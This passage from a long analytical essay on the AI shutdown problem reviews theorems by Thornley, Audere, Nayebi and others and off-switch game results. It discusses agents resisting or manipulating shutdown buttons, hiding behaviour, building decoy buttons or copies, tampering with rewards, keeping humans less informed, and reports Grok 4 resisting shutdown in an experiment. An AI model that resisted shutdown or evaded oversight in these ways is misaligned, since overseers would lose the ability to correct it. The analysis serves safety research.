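In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent must infer the human's goals, so it has a reason to keep the human informative, but the outcome depends on its beliefs. Carey and Everitt imagine two possible operators whose reports of their wishes are distorted by manipulation in different ways. The agent gains by manipulating the operator and then correcting for the distortion. But if it has the wrong operator in mind, it corrects in the wrong way, and they put the resulting expected utility at −2/3. An agent that followed instructions without manipulating the operator would get 2/3 with either one. The method fails to secure obedience when the agent is wrong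 about the human, which is when people most need to be able to correct it.

The paper's own algorithm, constrained optimisation, has the agent maximise any chosen reward among the policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. By definition, it returns such a policy if one exists.

### What the guarantee needs

The constraints in constrained optimisation are difficult to check because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. A designer who could write down that utility function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility as protection against mistakes in the utility function, and Carey and Everitt concede that an algorithm that takes the true function as an input would not be satisfactory.

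Carey and Everitt hope that vigilance and caution can be approximated. Debate between AI advisers or tools for detecting lies might help to keep people vigilant, and methods that favour small or reversible effects might stand in for caution. The definition sets a high standard, since it requires vigilance with probability 1, but the proof also shows what happens below it. If the human fails to request a needed shutdown with probability *p*, and continuing is worse than shutdown by an average of *L* in those cases, the guarantee drops from E[U(S = 0)] to E[U(S = 0)] − pL. Rare lapses are therefore tolerable when *L* is limited, but nobody knows how large it could be for the powerful systems that Carey and Everitt have in mind.

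Constant supervision may also be impractical, which is Carey and Everitt's main reason for considering shutdown alignment instead. Obedience can be defined without reference to anyone's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Pulling the plug is enough for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and useless for one that has delegated its work to other agents.

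The guarantee also does not ensure that the agent is useful. An agent that always shuts down immediately is shutdown instructable as long as its shutdown does no harm, so the definition omits the shutdown problem's requirement that the agent pursue its goals competently. Constrained optimisation partly addresses this by maximising a reward within the constraints.

Carey (2024), *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, is a doctoral thesis that includes the shutdown paper and an extended version of the 2021 paper. It adds the impact incentive, which covers some of what the instrumental control incentive leaves out. An impact incentive is an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps the agent or is only a side effect. An indifferent agent that manipulates its overseer for an unrelated bonus could therefore have an impact incentive on the shutdown request without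 having an instrumental control incentive on it. The thesis is entirely theoretical.

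## Whether newer impossibility theorems repeat the results on indifference

Carey and Everitt defined safe shutdown without assuming anything about an agent's preferences. Since 2023, other authors have started from those preferences and proved that agents with apparently reasonable ones will interfere with a shutdown button or fail some other requirement. Soares and colleagues proved similar results in 2015 for agents that maximise expected utility. The newer theorems go further only if they cover other kinds of agents or rule out other designs.

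### Preferences without a utility function

Thornley describes an agent by its preferences between histories, which are sequences of states and actions, and between lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories according to the agent's beliefs. Given two lotteries, the agent may prefer one, be indifferent, or have a "preferential gap", meaning that it neither ranks one above the other nor treats them as equally good. If one of the lotteries then improves slightly, an indifferent agent will prefer the improved lottery, but an agent with a gap may still have no preference.

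In Thornley's First Theorem, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, and it then expects a press with probability *g*. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause one, which raises it to *h*. The choice affects nothing else. The theorem assumes six conditions, listed here with Thornley's view of what would follow if designers built an agent that violated them.

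| Condition | Meaning | If an agent violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available | Shows some promise; Armstrong's indifferent agents do this |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and evaluates its present options accordingly | It can't think even one step ahead, so it is unlikely to be useful |
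| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Histories that differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button are equally good | A natural idea, but hard to train reliably |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference | Perhaps trainable, but with no clear gain in safety |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Perhaps trainable, but with no clear gain in safety |
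| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | It lacks a precondition for sensible action under uncertainty |

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects after no press to what it expects after a press will reliably try to prevent the press. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. The proof has four steps:

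1. By Backward Induction, the agent treats each option as a lottery between continuing and stopping.
2. By the two indifference conditions, continuing is equally good whichever option the agent chose, and so is stopping.
3. By Transitivity, a preference for continuing after one option therefore holds after all three.
4. By Better Chances, an agent with that preference chooses the option with the highest chance of continuing, which is to prevent the press.

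### The case that indifference was designed to cancel

For an agent that maximises expected utility, this theorem reduces to a line of algebra. Let *c* be the expected utility of continuing and *s* that of stopping. Leaving the button alone is worth gs + (1 − g)c, and preventing a press is worth fs + (1 − f)c. The gain from preventing a press is therefore

(g − f)(c − s),

and the gain from causing one is (h − g)(s − c). Since g − f and h − g are both positive, the agent's choice depends only on whether *c* is larger than *s*. With the first section's figures, free interference would gain the agent (0.5 − 0.1) × (10 − 0) = 4.

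Utility indifference adds compensation to *s* until it equals *c*. Both gains are then zero, whatever the values of *f*, *g* and *h*. Soares and colleagues had already covered this case by proving that an agent will use resources to prevent a press if its payoff for shutting down is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. For agents that maximise expected utility, the First Theorem therefore rederives their result.

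The full theorem also covers some agents that do not maximise expected utility. For example, an agent might compare its options first by the chance that they break the law, and use the number of facts it discovers only to break ties. No number of facts could make up for even the smallest increase in that chance, so the agent does not maximise expected utility, but it can still meet all six conditions. An agent with preferential gaps can also meet them, as long as it has no gap between continuing and stopping in the case at hand.

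Splitting one assumption into six also gives designers more options. If the only premise is that the agent maximises expected utility, designers can avoid the conclusion only by adjusting the utilities, as Armstrong did. Thornley considers dropping each condition, asking whether a useful agent could violate it and whether doing so would make the agent safer. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

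The theorem does not show that trained systems meet its conditions. Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one. Grok 4 behaved less consistently than this in the Palisade experiment, resisting shutdown in 72% of trials with one instruction and complying in the rest.

### Thirty-six pairs and at most six ties

The First Theorem has no consequences for an agent that has no preference between continuing and stopping. Thornley's Second Theorem limits how often an agent can be in that position. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness (the agent has no preferential gaps). If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, Completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. By Transitivity, whatever it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and whatever it likes less than X it also likes less than Y.

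Thornley's example is an agent built to discover facts. Its history can be short or long, and it discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when two histories have the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short history with 3 facts and a long one with 2. It must then prefer a short history with 4 facts to that long one, and a long history with 3 facts to that short one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short history and at most one long history. There are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of one short and one long history, and it can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one history, and by the First Theorem it would use the button to get it.

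Thornley calls this example "unduly precise", since a useful agent need only generally prefer more facts. The figure of 30 out of 36 counts possible comparisons and doesn't measure how often an agent with access to its button would face any of them.

In terms of utilities, the result means that two rising lists of six numbers can have at most six numbers in common. The fixed payoff of 2015 had the same weakness, because a payoff of 10 is right only while continuing is also worth 10. If the agent wins the lottery, continuing is worth more, and the agent again has a reason to resist shutdown. So for expected utility maximisers, the Second Theorem adds little beyond a clear way of counting.

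The main contribution of Thornley's paper is to identify Completeness as an assumption. Every expected utility maximiser has complete preferences, so Soares and colleagues' framework could not represent an agent that ranks short histories against each other and long ones against each other, but never a short one against a long one. That agent could have no preference in any of the 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer. Thornley mentions incomplete preferences as work in progress, and they became the basis of his later proposal, POST (preferences only between same-length trajectories).

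### The price of patience

The discussion so far has assumed that interference takes no time or resources. In practice it takes both, which might be enough to deter the agent. Thornley's Third Theorem addresses this possibility. He writes a history as a list of utilities, one for each time step, so ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means 6 units at the first step, 2 at the second, and shutdown at the third. The theorem keeps the three conditions of the Second Theorem and adds that histories with the same utilities and the same time of shutdown are equally good.

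A patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose the fact-discovering agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and sees no value in an extra step with no discoveries. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, because it is patient.
2. It is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because the extra step brings no facts.
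3. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

The agent will therefore give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent shutdown at the second. In general, a patient agent that prefers continuing to shutting down will sometimes accept an early loss to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers shutting down will accept an early loss to cause it. An agent that is exactly indifferent will do either, depending on what the loss would bring. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept.

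In the example, the agent's sacrifice gains it 101 facts as well as a later shutdown, and it would give up nothing for the extra step alone. This is again the argument that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, with the addition that the agent will make a sacrifice to delay shutdown when continuing lets it do more. When the agent starts out indifferent, the theorem shows that this indifference is fragile, because any improvement in what the agent could do by continuing makes it prefer to continue.

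Thornley concludes that designers face a trade-off. They could train an impatient agent by rewarding early discoveries more than late ones, but an agent that ignores the future is of little use, and the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button. The approach would work only if manipulation always required a greater sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

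The power-seeking theorems also depend on how patient the agent is. Krakovna and Kramar's result holds only when the discount factor γ is high enough, and the strongest theorems of Turner and colleagues assume no discounting. Under Thornley's condition, an agent that discounts will give up *e* units now to gain *x* units one step later if *e* is less than γx. For a gain of 100, it would give up as much as 50 at γ = 0.5 and 90 at γ = 0.9. The preference for 101 facts over 50 requires γ to be above 50/101, or about 0.495.

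In Krakovna and Kramar's model, a higher discount factor, meaning more patience, increases the number of goals under which an agent avoids shutdown. In Thornley's, the agent's preferences are fixed, and greater patience means it will give up more to get the outcome it prefers. His theorem doesn't specify whether that outcome is continuing or shutting down, whereas the power-seeking theorems are about which of the two most goals favour. The results could be combined. Thornley's conditions imply that a useful agent will usually care whether the shutdown button is pressed, and the counting argument, if it were right to assume that goals are equally likely, would imply that the agent usually prefers that nobody press it.

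Neither result follows from the other, and Thornley's proof uses no reward functions or permutations. He cites Turner and colleagues' 2021 paper but not Krakovna and Kramar's. By the first section's standard, that omission is not an oversight, because Krakovna and Kramar's theorem neither implies nor contradicts anything he proves.

### Thornley's debts to earlier work

None of Thornley's proofs depends on the dozen works listed in his footnote on the shutdown problem, a question the first section left open. The only outside result in the proofs is a lemma about transitive preferences from the economist Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. The problem itself, however, comes from Soares and colleagues, and the acknowledgements thank Nate Soares and Ryan Carey, among others, for discussion and feedback, a form of influence that a list of references would not show.

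In the main text, Thornley describes his theorems as more general than others in the literature. In a footnote, he compares them with the 2015 results, which he takes to show that an agent whose choices fit some expected utility function will often have a reason to influence its shutdown button, in one direction or the other. He argues that his theorems go beyond those results by covering a wider class of agents, giving conditions under which an incentive leads to action, and identifying trade-offs that involve patience and discrimination, his word for having many preferences.

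Thornley's theorems are more general in that they cover a wider class of agents, as the examples above show, but they do not imply everything in the 2015 paper. Soares and colleagues also proved that an agent compensated for being shut down has flaws, such as a willingness to write software that cannot halt, and Thornley's theorems do not cover that agent. He observes that agents with Armstrong's correcting term violate Option Set Independence, and he refers readers to Soares and colleagues for how these agents still fail.

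Thornley gives no derivation of this observation, but it follows from how the compensation works. Suppose an agent has discovered 4 facts when somebody presses the button. The compensation makes stopping at 4 worth 10 if the agent could otherwise have expected to reach 10, and worth 20 if it could have expected 20. The agent therefore prefers a history in which it is certain to discover 15 facts to stopping at 4 in the first situation, but prefers stopping at 4 in the second, although the two histories have not changed. Within a single decision problem, the compensated agent still has an ordinary utility function. It violates the condition only across problems in which it has different prospects.

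Thornley's theorems thus leave indifference open as one possible solution, and the 2015 results show what is wrong with it. Thornley credits the correcting term to Armstrong's 2015 paper on value selection and does not cite the 2010 report in which Armstrong introduced the method.

### A bet on a war

Another impossibility proof appeared on LessWrong, an internet forum where much early work on AI safety was published, in May 2023. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, considered an agent that should pursue a utility function *U* while being indifferent to some event, such as its own shutdown. Audere proposed two conditions:

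- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected utility given that the event happens, and also given that it does not, the agent prefers that action.

Weak indifference is meant to describe an agent that won't give up anything to change the event's probability. Audere proved that no agent can always meet both conditions without circular preferences.

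In the proof, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can profit by betting on the result. Its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. A courier carries the bet to one of the countries and charges 0.1 if the bet is against that country. He also argues eloquently for peace and will probably persuade the king he visits to surrender.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
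|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, a sane bettor bets on Southland. But sending the same bet to Southland is better by 0.1 whoever wins, so weak indifference favours sending it there. Once the courier is going to Southland, a sane bettor bets on Northland. Sending that bet to Northland is again better by 0.1 whoever wins, so the agent goes back to sending the courier to Northland. Audere showed that a similar problem exists for every utility function that does not rate all outcomes equally.

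A commenter restated the story in terms closer to shutdown. Northland's victory stands for the agent's continued operation. Sending the courier to Northland stands for behavior that looks dangerous and so makes shutdown likely, and a bet on Northland stands for an investment that pays off only if the agent keeps running.

Audere applied the proof to the compensated agent of 2015, which satisfies the indifference condition and must therefore make insane bets. The agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is very likely. In this part of the post, Audere rederived the "effective disbelief" that Soares and colleagues had found in their own design. The post credits Soares and colleagues, its only listed reference.

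The impossibility result itself is new compared with that work. Soares and colleagues showed that one formula leads to bad bets, whereas Audere's proof applies to any agent without circular preferences. Unlike Thornley's Second and Third Theorems, it does not assume Completeness. An agent with preferential gaps avoids this result only if it lacks a preference that one of the two conditions requires, so its designers still have to choose which condition to give up. Thornley's journal article does not cite the proof, but his 2024 forum post on incomplete preferences links to it.

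None of the commenters named an earlier proof. One mentioned two earlier methods: "naive utility mixing", from the website Arbital's page on utility indifference, and an approach by Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah that ignores an action's effects through a chosen channel. The same commenter then sketched a new proposal that, apart from weights the designer chooses, is the objective Carey and Everitt analyse as Taylor's causal indifference. The commenter noticed the resemblance to Taylor's work but thought the new formula simplified it, so the proposal seems to be a partial rederivation.

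Audere's example also shows a drawback of that method, which adds up the expected utilities for the two possible events using fixed weights. With equal weights and the same utility function for both events, the two bets on the country that the courier visits score 1.0 + 0.0 = 1.0, and the other two score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The agent therefore chooses a bet with a true expected utility of 0.1 over one worth 0.8. It meets weak indifference but fails sane pure bets, because its fixed weights replace the real probabilities.

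Other commenters doubted that the conditions were desirable. One imagined an AI that could raise human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of shutdown is close to zero either way, so sane pure bets favours the virus if it works faster. This is a serious objection to treating the condition as a requirement, since an agent can make shutdown unlikely either by doing good work or by corrupting the people who would ask for shutdown. Another pointed out that shutdown can be evidence of low utility, in which case an agent perhaps should not be indifferent to it.

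Audere also gave a more intuitive version of indifference, in which the agent is indifferent between two actions if they have the same expected utility given the event and the same expected utility given its absence. The argument that this version leads to the same contradiction assumes that there is a further action with one action's utilities and the other's probability of shutdown. A commenter reasonably asked how one would construct such an action, but the proof with the four bets does not depend on the answer.

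### Nayebi's no-go proposition

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a proposition that he describes as generalising the shutdown-resistance results of Soares and colleagues. It concerns agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards in a Markov decision process in which they see only part of the state. He adds three elements to this setting:

1. OFF, an action that puts the agent in a state with zero reward forever.
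2. REWIRE, an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
3. A set of catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but which give the agent positive rewards.

According to the proposition, no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 conditions across every environment that contains these elements. Nayebi uses the proposition to motivate a design with five separate utility functions, but the design's guarantees do not depend on it.

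The proof's argument about shutdown is that an agent will not choose OFF, which is worth zero, if continuing is worth more. This is the coffee argument again, and it assumes that continuing is worth more, which is the claim most in need of proof. It also does not show that the agent violates any of the five conditions. OFF is the agent's own action, and the proposition's model contains no human who presses a button or asks for shutdown, so an agent that declines OFF has not disobeyed anyone or prevented a press. The 2015 conditions even require that the agent have no incentive to cause its own shutdown.

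The argument relies mainly on REWIRE. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ordinary rewards of at most 1, honest work is worth at most 10, while a replacement reward of 3 at every step is worth 30. Nayebi concludes that the agent will choose REWIRE whenever it can, whatever it believes about the state of the world. It then has no reason to pursue its original task, which violates the fifth condition. This argument would still hold if OFF were deleted from the model, but without REWIRE the remaining argument about shutdown would not establish a violation.

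The part about catastrophe adds a state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophic one, and gives the added state half the replacement reward. An agent that could use REWIRE would not need to go there. The addition also makes the replacement reward exactly twice the largest ordinary reward, but the proposition assumes it is more than twice. A smaller reward in the added state would satisfy the assumption, but it would only show that an agent with a badly chosen reward may do harm in pursuit of it.

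The proposition is therefore mainly a result about reward tampering. It extends the 2015 setting of Soares and colleagues to many time steps and partial information, but it fixes the reward after shutdown at zero, whereas they considered every fixed payoff and then a varying one. It does not test utility indifference. In his introduction, Nayebi cites a 2021 paper by Everitt and other researchers that uses causal influence diagrams to study reward tampering, but he cites it as work on shutdown incentives.

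Nayebi's references do not include Thornley's article, which had appeared the year before. This case meets the first section's test for an overlooked result. An agent that maximises a sum of rewards satisfies the assumptions about preferences in Thornley's First Theorem, and the theorem concerns a button that the agent can stop people from pressing. The theorem would have shown that the second condition is violated, which Nayebi's argument about OFF does not establish.

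### Whether a request changes what the agent prefers

Thorstad does not dispute the proof of Thornley's First Theorem, but questions its relevance to shutdown requests. A dog that picks up something foul on a walk may generally prefer eating it to leaving it, but prefer to drop it once its owner says so. A machine could likewise prefer to continue in general and to stop if asked. Thornley's setting has a button but no request, so his theorem describes the preferences of an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop.

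Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The request could change the agent's behaviour by giving it evidence about the risk of continuing. Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 in a catastrophe, while stopping is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, continuing is worth 9.99 − 1 = 8.99. If an urgent request raises that chance to 2%, continuing is worth 9.8 − 20 = −10.2, and the agent prefers to stop. All six of Thornley's conditions can still hold, and the theorem then implies that the agent will try to cause the button to be pressed. This would still be a failure under Thornley's definition, which requires that the agent not cause a press, but not under Thorstad's, which drops that requirement.

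An agent might also care about respecting people's wishes for their own sake. It would then not regard defying a request and honouring it as equally good, even if everything else turned out the same. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Thornley had considered agents that violate this condition and argued that designers could not be confident of having trained one. They could reward an agent for not blocking a human's access to a button. But a powerful agent could also hide its behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button or create copies that ignore the real one. Training against each method might produce only specific aversions that leave other methods open. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. The worry that the aversions would be too specific resembles Soares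 and colleagues' argument against penalties for deception, which Thornley cites.

Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. That is a much stronger assumption than Thornley's claim that it is hard to make agents that always do what we want. Thorstad's example is a dog that does not always do what its owner wants but will not eat its owner. A defender of the theorems could assume that agents will badly misunderstand human preferences, or care little about them, even when people state them emphatically. Thorstad accepts that this would answer the objection but wants the assumption stated precisely and defended.

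A defender could point to the 2015 example of a machine that drugs people to satisfy them. A request to stop does not change the machine's choice, because the request gives it no reason to think the drugs have stopped working. The example shows that unconcern is possible, but not that training is likely to produce it.

Another reply does not require an unconcerned agent. To solve the shutdown problem, an agent must obey shutdown requests and also not prevent people from making them. An agent that treats requests as evidence about its goal has a reason to want to hear them, like the machine in the off-switch game. But an agent that wants both to continue and to obey any request it receives would do best if no request came. The dog, for example, might learn to eat things when its owner is not looking. A commenter on Audere's post described the same problem: an agent with both desires has an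 interest in making sure its users do not want to shut it down, and could do this by being helpful or by misleading them about how helpful it is.

Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against an argument that moves directly from the First Theorem to disobedience, but weaker against the concern that an agent will act before anyone asks it to stop. Thornley's result on patience is about such early action, and Thorstad discusses only the First Theorem.

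### The theorems in a legal argument

Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, also draws on the theorems in *The Law of Stop*, a legal article on who should have the authority to halt AI systems, on what evidence and by what means. Perez uses Thornley's three theorems to support the claims that sufficiently goal-directed systems are predicted to resist shutdown and that the qualities that make an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. Perez concludes that where a stop "cannot be assured from inside the agent", regulators should rely on controls that do not need the agent's cooperation, such as limits on its permissions.

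Thornley's theorems show that an agent which leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions, and Thornley presents them as a guide to finding a condition that the agent could safely violate. They do not rule out designing an agent so that it is certain to allow shutdown. For Perez's recommendation, it is enough that nobody can yet verify that a trained agent violates the right condition. Perez also relies on the experiments in which language models resisted shutdown despite instructions to allow it.

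## Whether newer results on the off-switch game repeat the original

Thornley's theorems describe agents with settled preferences about whether they continue. In the off-switch game, the machine is unsure what a human prefers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 that this machine never does worse by waiting for a rational human's decision. Since 2024, several papers have changed one of the game's assumptions and found that the machine may not wait. Researchers knew of some of these failures by 2018.

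### The objections known by 2018

The original paper had already shown that a machine may do better to bypass a human who makes mistakes. A year later, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* gave the value of waiting for any beliefs and any rates of error. Let *p* be the probability that the action is good, *G* its average benefit if it is good and *B* its average harm if it is bad. If the human is wrong with probability ε in either case, waiting is worth

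p(1 − ε)G − (1 − p)εB.

The theorem's printed statement has the wrong probability in the last term, but the proof has the right one. When acting at once is better than switching off, it follows that waiting is best only if

ε < (1 − p)B / (pG + (1 − p)B).

The other early objection concerned faults in the machine. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey imagined a machine with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which it does not suspect. In half of the faulty cases, the machine does 50 units of harm even if the human tells it to shut down. The expected harm is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units, more than the 2 units the human could gain at best. Hard-coding obedience gives the human 0.9 units on average, but only if the machine cannot avoid the state in which the instruction applies. Carey called the off-switch theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and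 added that wrong prior beliefs would cause the same trouble.

### A rational human who knows less than the machine

In the original game, the human knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. The human and the machine have the same goal, and each sees only part of the situation.

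In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
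|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the human agrees. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits for the human's answer only when the code is modern. With legacy code, the human would always answer wrongly, refusing when the code would have worked and agreeing when it would have failed. With modern code, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

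The 2017 formula recommends the same choices if we count the human's ignorance as error. With legacy code, ε is 1, so waiting is worth −1/2 and acting is worth 1. With modern code, ε is 0, so waiting is worth 2.5 and acting is worth 0. Researchers therefore already knew that a machine may bypass a human who would answer wrongly. Garber and colleagues discovered that even a human who reasons perfectly can be in this position.

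"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" also proves that always waiting for the human's decision is still optimal, as in the original game, if the machine's observations add nothing to what the human knows. This is true even if the human doesn't know everything. The machine never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to what the machine knows.

Between these extremes, the machine does not always wait more often as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues showed this with an example that has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

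| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the machine should always wait. The human refuses on versions 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0, for an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the human sees the full number, the human does better to agree on version 1.1, because code B gains more there than code A loses. The human can't tell the two types apart, so waiting no longer prevents code A's loss of 2 on version 1.1 and only blocks its gain of 1 on version 1.0. The machine therefore runs code A at once and waits only with code B, which raises the average to 8/6 = 4/3.

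More information never lowers the best result the two can achieve, but it can make the machine wait less. So can giving the machine less information or letting it send more messages. In one construction, one extra message takes the machine from always waiting to almost never waiting. The problem disappears if the machine can report everything it has seen. In the file-deletion game, it would only need to report the type of code, and the pair could then get (3 + 5)/4 = 2 with a machine that always waits.

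Garber and colleagues suggest that the machine's waiting is a signal, since a human who knows the machine's plan can infer from it that the code is modern. But the counterexamples also hold for a human who ignores this signal. Giving such a human more information can lower the payoff, so the machine could have an incentive to keep the human less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that a machine that bypasses people only when this serves them better can still be a concern, because the payoff may not capture everything people care about. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability is useful here because it does not treat the highest payoff as the only aim. In the file-deletion game, a machine that always waits meets all three of their conditions: it obeys, the human refuses whenever running the code looks worse than stopping, and stopping is worth 0. The optimal machine fails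 the obedience condition, because no request can stop it from running legacy code. Guaranteed obedience therefore lowers the payoff in this game from 7/4 to 1, a loss of 3/4. Garber and colleagues discuss Carey and Everitt's paper, but only to contrast its comparison of algorithms with their own study of information. Nayebi later adapted their game for his own design.

### Wrong answers and unwanted information

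Neth (2025), a philosopher, raises objections to the same theorem in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. One is that the human's answer may be misleading. In Neth's example, an AI assistant has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's answer is always right, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she says yes 90% of the time and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. But her answer might be wrong because the line is noisy, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Neth calculates that if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking.

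The 2017 formula gives the same figure. With *p* = 0.9, *G* = 45 and *B* = 5, the limit is 0.5/(40.5 + 0.5), or about 1.2%. Neth cites Carey's paper but not *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, whose theorem covers this case. That theorem therefore counts as an overlooked result under the first section's test. Neth also says the original paper assumes perfect access to the human's preferences. Its main theorem does, but a later part of the paper drops the assumption.

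The 1.2% limit depends on when people make mistakes. In Neth's example, Alice is as likely to be wrong about a hotel she would love as about one she would barely like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Under that assumption, Alice could make mistakes about 8% of the time before asking her became the worse option.

Neth's discussion does add a useful distinction between deferring and learning. A machine that reasons as the standard theory requires has nothing to lose by asking a person, provided it can still act against the answer. But if Alice is wrong 2% of the time, the assistant will book the hotel even after she says no, because booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. The theorem that free information never has negative value, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to explain their result, therefore supports listening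 to people but not necessarily obeying them.

This is a problem because the game was meant to spare designers from writing down the right reward function. If answers can be wrong, deference depends on the machine's prior beliefs, which may be just as hard to get right. Carey had made a similar point about priors using examples of faulty machines, but Neth's assistant may be reasoning perfectly well.

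Neth's other argument is that a machine might prefer not to have the information. The theorem about free information that the mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Decision theorists have long known that other agents sometimes refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading, and an agent that doubts its own ability to process the evidence may avoid it too. Neth expects advanced systems to have such doubts, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable.

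No objection from before 2019 relied on this idea, but it doesn't affect the original theorem. In the original game, the human's decision takes effect automatically, so waiting for a rational human is at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever the action's utility turns out to be. The machine therefore doesn't need expected utility or correct updating to prefer waiting. Neth notes in a footnote that the argument about information applies when the machine hears the answer and then decides for itself. The argument is therefore best read as a warning against systems that treat a stop request as advice.

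Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove that machines will defer faces a dilemma, because strong assumptions may not hold for real systems and weak ones may not be enough for a proof. A single failure could be irreversible. In an example Neth takes from Russell, a machine is so confident in its plan to stop climate change that it goes ahead without asking and permanently turns the sky orange. Neth leaves open whether some intermediate set of assumptions would work. Carey had already suggested looking for one in a small shutdown module whose code people could verify, and which would work even if the rest of the system's beliefs were wrong.

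### A stop command that no task can outweigh

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) begins by crediting the original results and proving them again for a machine that learns a human's preferences from examples of their choices. These proofs first appeared in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a machine that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred to the human.

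They also found that forcing people to choose can undermine the machine's deference. Someone who can't rank two options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. This looks irrational to the machine, and if it is certain of the human's utility, it then has no reason to wait for the human's decision. Developers usually force such choices when they collect human ratings to train language models.

Benavoli and colleagues then treat shutdown as a special case of the game. Each option combines a way of doing the task with a choice about shutting down, and the machine knows whether the human has told it to shut down. They require that the machine not block a commanded shutdown, that it not shut down without a command, and that its preferences about tasks be independent of its preferences about shutdown. By a standard theorem, this independence makes the total utility a sum of a task term and a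 shutdown term. The machine can then meet the first two requirements only if the shutdown term depends on the command, for example through a bonus γ for doing what the human said.

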